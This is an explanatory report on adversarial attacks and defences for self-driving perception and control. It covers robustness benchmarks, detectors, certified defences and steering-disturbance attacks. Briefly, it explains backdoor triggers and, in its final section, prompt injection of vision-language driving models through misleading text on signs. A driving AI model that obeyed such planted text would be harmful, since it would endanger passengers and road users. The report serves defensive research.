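Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed testing models on held-out attacks, which are types that developers do not use in training. They trained 48 models on photographs from 100 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their main measure averages a model's scores against six held-out types, including warped images and artificial fog and snow. Each score is the model's accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy they achieved by training against that attack.

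The table shows what happened when they trained models against small changes to every pixel.

| Largest change in training (brightness levels) | Accuracy on normal images | Score against the trained type | Average score against six unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

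Training against mild disturbances helped the model resist both the attack used in training and unseen attacks. Training against stronger disturbances made it still better at resisting the training attack but worse at resisting the others. A developer who tested only the training attack would have chosen one of the models trained against the strongest disturbances, which was also among the least accurate on normal images.

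Training against attacks limited by their combined change across the image, instead of the change to each pixel, gave a higher held-out average of 50.7. This training improved scores substantially against every unseen type except fog, a condition that cars have to drive in. Training against both kinds of change at once took twice the computing power and raised the average only to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the average for one network from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on normal images. It improves the average less than adversarial training does, but takes much less computing power.

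A 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expanded the collection to 19 attacks, used eight of them for the main test, and reported plain accuracy. After training against small pixel changes, ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 38.9% of images correctly under those changes but averaged 10% against the eight unseen attacks. Its accuracy on the eight ranged from 0.7% when coloured polygons covered parts of the image to 23.9% for a wood-grain pattern. DINOv2, a large general-purpose model, did best in the main comparison, averaging 27.7% without adversarial training.

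These figures understate robustness in one respect, because the simulated attacker has full access to the model and tailors the disturbance to each image, whereas a poster by the road has to work from many distances and angles. But they may also overstate it, since the test includes only attacks that researchers have thought of. The eight attacks have been public for years, so developers can now prepare for them, and a high score today would be weaker evidence of robustness to new attacks.

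### Better models, cleaned images and attack detectors

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined factors other than the choice of training attack. It compared 1,440 ways of adapting existing image models to new tasks with little training data. The models were trained against small pixel changes and tested on 23 types of disturbance, most of them unseen in training. Convolutional networks, an older design that analyses small regions of an image, often did best if they had first been trained on a large set of labelled images. When computing power for the adaptation was scarce, the best starting point was a model that had already undergone adversarial training. A carmaker can therefore gain some robustness to unseen attacks by choosing a different model. However, the experiments covered only classification, whereas a car also has to locate objects and judge their distance.

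*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) distinguishes robustness to several known attacks from robustness to unforeseen ones, and studies how to keep training a model as new attacks appear. In a car, this retraining would be a form of patching, with the same delays.

Purification tries to remove the disturbance from an image before the perception model analyses it. According to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), adversarially trained models resist only the kinds of attack they were trained on, while purification also works against unseen kinds. But many purifiers rely on a second model that has learned what normal images look like. When one trained on a small image collection was used to clean pictures from a similar collection, accuracy dropped significantly, with or without an attack.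 This kind of purifier therefore copes worse with unfamiliar scenes, which a car encounters every day.

A detector can also generalise well to attacks that resemble the one it was trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one type of attack at a time and tested it on eight. After training on a basic attack called FGSM, the detector averaged 99.8% accuracy on other attacks that use the same general approach. Against the least similar attack, its F1 score was 84.4%. Most of the "unseen" attacks in this test are similar to FGSM, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to performance against a new kind of attack. Even 99.8% accuracy could mean many false alarms an hour, because a car checks many images.

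### From a misread image to a crash

These percentages don't measure how often cars would crash. A car may misread a sign in one image and correct itself in the next, or its map may already contain the speed limit, but a single wrong decision at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe an early dispute in which researchers who photographed altered stop signs found in 2017 that the signs did not consistently fool object detectors as the distance and angle changed. Later attacks were designed to withstand such changes.

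The survey's three matrices trace how an attack on a model can end in physical harm:

- The life-cycle matrix sorts attacks by when they happen: during data collection, training or use. Patches belong to the last stage. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.
- The exposure–impact matrix links weaknesses to consequences. For example, similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so a pattern developed against one may also work on others. A fleet in which every car runs the same model could then have a common-mode failure.
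- The stack–threat matrix sorts attacks by the part of the driving system they affect. A shirt that hides a pedestrian is an attack on perception. A stop sign that the car reads as a 45 mph limit is classed as an attack on planning, since the car still detects a sign but makes the wrong decision about its route or speed.

These distinctions help because a defence that works against one attack may not work against another. A second sensor may still detect the pedestrian but is less likely to correct the speed limit. The matrices do not show how likely each attack is or how often it leads to a crash.

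Most of the evidence does not come from real driving. Of the papers in the survey, 158 are about computer vision in general and only 79 are about autonomous systems. Even defences designed for autonomous systems are mostly tested on perception alone. Simulators can show whether a misread image leads to a collision, but small differences in their settings can change the results markedly. Tests on real vehicles are rarer. In the driver-assistance experiments, a perception attack caused a Lexus to hit a mock-up car. This shows that such attacks can cause collisions outside a simulator, but not how often they would succeed in traffic.

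### How the Lancaster survey scores defences

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that a defence for an autonomous system must work in real time, adapt to new attacks, produce results that people can interpret, and run on modest hardware. They scored 30 defences from 0 to 1 on each requirement and combined the marks as follows:

score = 5 × (real-time + adaptability + interpretability + efficiency) / 4

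Only one defence scored five. It finds suspicious patches and fills them in using the surrounding scene. Half of the 30 defences scored at least four after rounding, which makes the field look more ready than the survey's conclusion that only a minority are close to ready. Only ten received full marks for real-time operation. The score does not measure whether a defence protects the whole driving system in realistic conditions, and the survey finds that few have been shown to do so.

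The marks rest partly on expert judgement, and some are hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The survey describes certified defences as poor at adapting to new attacks because their mathematical guarantee covers only disturbances within a set limit, yet all three certified defences it scored received full marks for adaptability. One detector has 3.75 points in the detailed assessment but 3 in the summary. The scores can help a carmaker find candidates, but the difference between a 4 and a 4.5 is not a sound reason to choose one defence over another.

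### Checks while the car is driving

The defences that run while the car is moving differ greatly in speed. The survey's times were measured on different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 30 m/s.

| Check | Processing time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Do different sensors agree? | 8 ms | 0.2 m |
| Is the apparent motion physically possible? | 9 ms | 0.3 m |
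| Does a region look out of place? If so, fill it in | 11 ms | 0.3 m |
| Is a region unusually dense in detail? | 54 ms | 1.6 m |
| Are successive readings consistent? | 143 ms | 4.3 m |
| Rebuild the whole image with a diffusion model | 2.3 s | 69 m |

Rebuilding the image is far too slow for emergency braking or steering. The other checks could fit within the 0.55 seconds available in a sharp swerve, although a check that compares images over time may also have to wait for more images. Waiting for five more at 20 images a second adds 0.25 seconds.

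A fast check is of little use if an attacker can design a patch that passes it. Kaufmann and colleagues require every defence in their benchmark to let the simulated attacker calculate how each change to the image affects the model's answer. Some earlier defences had only hidden this information and turned out to be ineffective. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers often get past detectors and image filters. Their scoring doesn't separately rate whether a defence withstands an attacker who knows how it works, so even a score of five doesn't show that it would.

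Each type of check has a different blind spot:

- **Appearance.** A filter that looks for dense detail may miss a plainer patch, though making a patch plainer may also make it less effective.
- **Agreement between sensors.** Lidar can reveal a pedestrian whose shirt misleads the camera, because the shirt's pattern does not change the person's shape. It is much less help with a misread sign, and the specially shaped objects described earlier misled camera and lidar together.
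- **Consistency over time.** A pedestrian who vanishes between two images is suspicious. If the car never detected the pedestrian in the first place, there is no change to notice.

A car can also check a sign by comparing it with older pictures of the same place. The survey reports that one such system was 100% effective against recent attacks on traffic-sign recognition. But a car that relied on the old pictures would ignore a new sign put up after they were taken.

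Certified defences are the main exception to the problem of informed attackers, because their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how they work. PatchCleanser, for example, masks different parts of an image in turn and compares the model's answers. If the patch is small enough, some of the masks hide it completely. According to the survey, the guarantee covers patches of up to 2% of the image. A poster that fills 2% of a car's camera image at 20 metres fills about 8% at ten metres, so the guarantee can lapse as the car gets close. The car could keep its earlier answer as it approaches, but it would need to be sure that it was still looking at the same object.

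### Three driving designs under steering disturbances

Adversarial training has similar limits in driving models. *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares three designs in a simulator while brief disturbances push the steering off course. The images are unaltered, so the experiment tests how well each design handles disturbed steering, not misleading images.

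The modular design had separate parts for planning and control, including a feedback controller that corrected any deviation from the planned path. The end-to-end design used a single neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The feature-fused design also used a network, but gave it a short list of values such as the car's speed and deviation from the path. Each car had to overtake six slower vehicles on a motorway at 58 km/h, and the disturbances came during lane changes and overtaking.

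No design was best under all conditions. The modular car followed its path accurately under weak disturbances but was highly vulnerable to strong ones. The end-to-end car withstood strong disturbances better but was less precise under weak ones and in normal driving. The feature-fused car was stable until the disturbance passed a threshold, and then its performance dropped sharply.

In an earlier simulator study, *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues measured how long successful attacks took to cause a side collision. The average was 0.87 seconds for an end-to-end car and 1.14 seconds for a modular one, similar to the steering deadlines calculated earlier. They also retrained the end-to-end car with disturbances present. It then drove better under attack but worse without one, and changing the mix of normal and disturbed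 training runs only partly solved this problem. Adding a second network for attacks, while keeping the first for normal driving, avoided the loss. But the developers still needed to know the attacker's strategy in advance, so this defence does not cover unforeseen attacks.

The 2025 paper therefore proposes a path correction system that combines two of the designs. The modular car's feedback controller controls the car during normal driving. A detector compares the car's movement with a simple model of its motion, and if it raises an alarm, a learned controller adds corrections to the steering. This reduced deviation from the path by up to 78%. At best, a one-metre deviation, enough to take a car out of its lane, would shrink to 22 centimetres.

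The combination makes sense because a detector of this kind tends to miss weak disturbances, which the feedback controller handles well. But the learned part trains against simulated attacks, so the 78% may not hold for a very different disturbance. The driving agents were also tuned for one motorway scenario, and the researchers note that the agents may perform worse on other types of road.

### Text that a driving model can read

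Some newer driving and robot systems use vision-language models, which take in images and written instructions together. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give DriveVLM and CarLLaVA as examples in driving. These models can interpret unusual situations that a fixed list of object categories would miss, such as a handwritten notice about a flooded road. But their ability to read also makes a new kind of attack possible, because the model may treat words on a poster as an instruction.

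Misleading text differs from an adversarial patch in that the model may read it correctly but give the words authority they do not have. Training against small pixel changes does not address this, and neither does a check for strange patterns, since a printed sentence looks normal. Lidar cannot help if the sign is a real object in a plausible place. The attacker may not need access to the model, because the words themselves carry the message.

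The Lancaster survey lists malicious prompts among the attacks on models in use, but it gives no success rates for them, and none of the 30 defences it scores is designed to stop them. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether a car that can read text is safe from misleading text.

A car has to obey some of the text it sees, so removing all text from the images would be too crude. The wording alone does not show whether "Road closed" is a genuine warning or a prank. A more promising approach is to let the language model describe the scene but not control the car directly. A separate program could accept only a short list of manoeuvres from the model, and the braking and steering monitors described earlier could check each one. Instructions with large consequences, such as leaving the planned route, could also require support from the map, an official traffic feed or a remote operator.

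Developers could test such a system the way Kang and colleagues tested image models, by holding out some wordings, languages and positions during training and then testing on them. Monitors that use independent sensors could stop a car from following a sign into an obstacle. They would be much less useful against a sign that makes the car pull over, because pulling over is normally safe.
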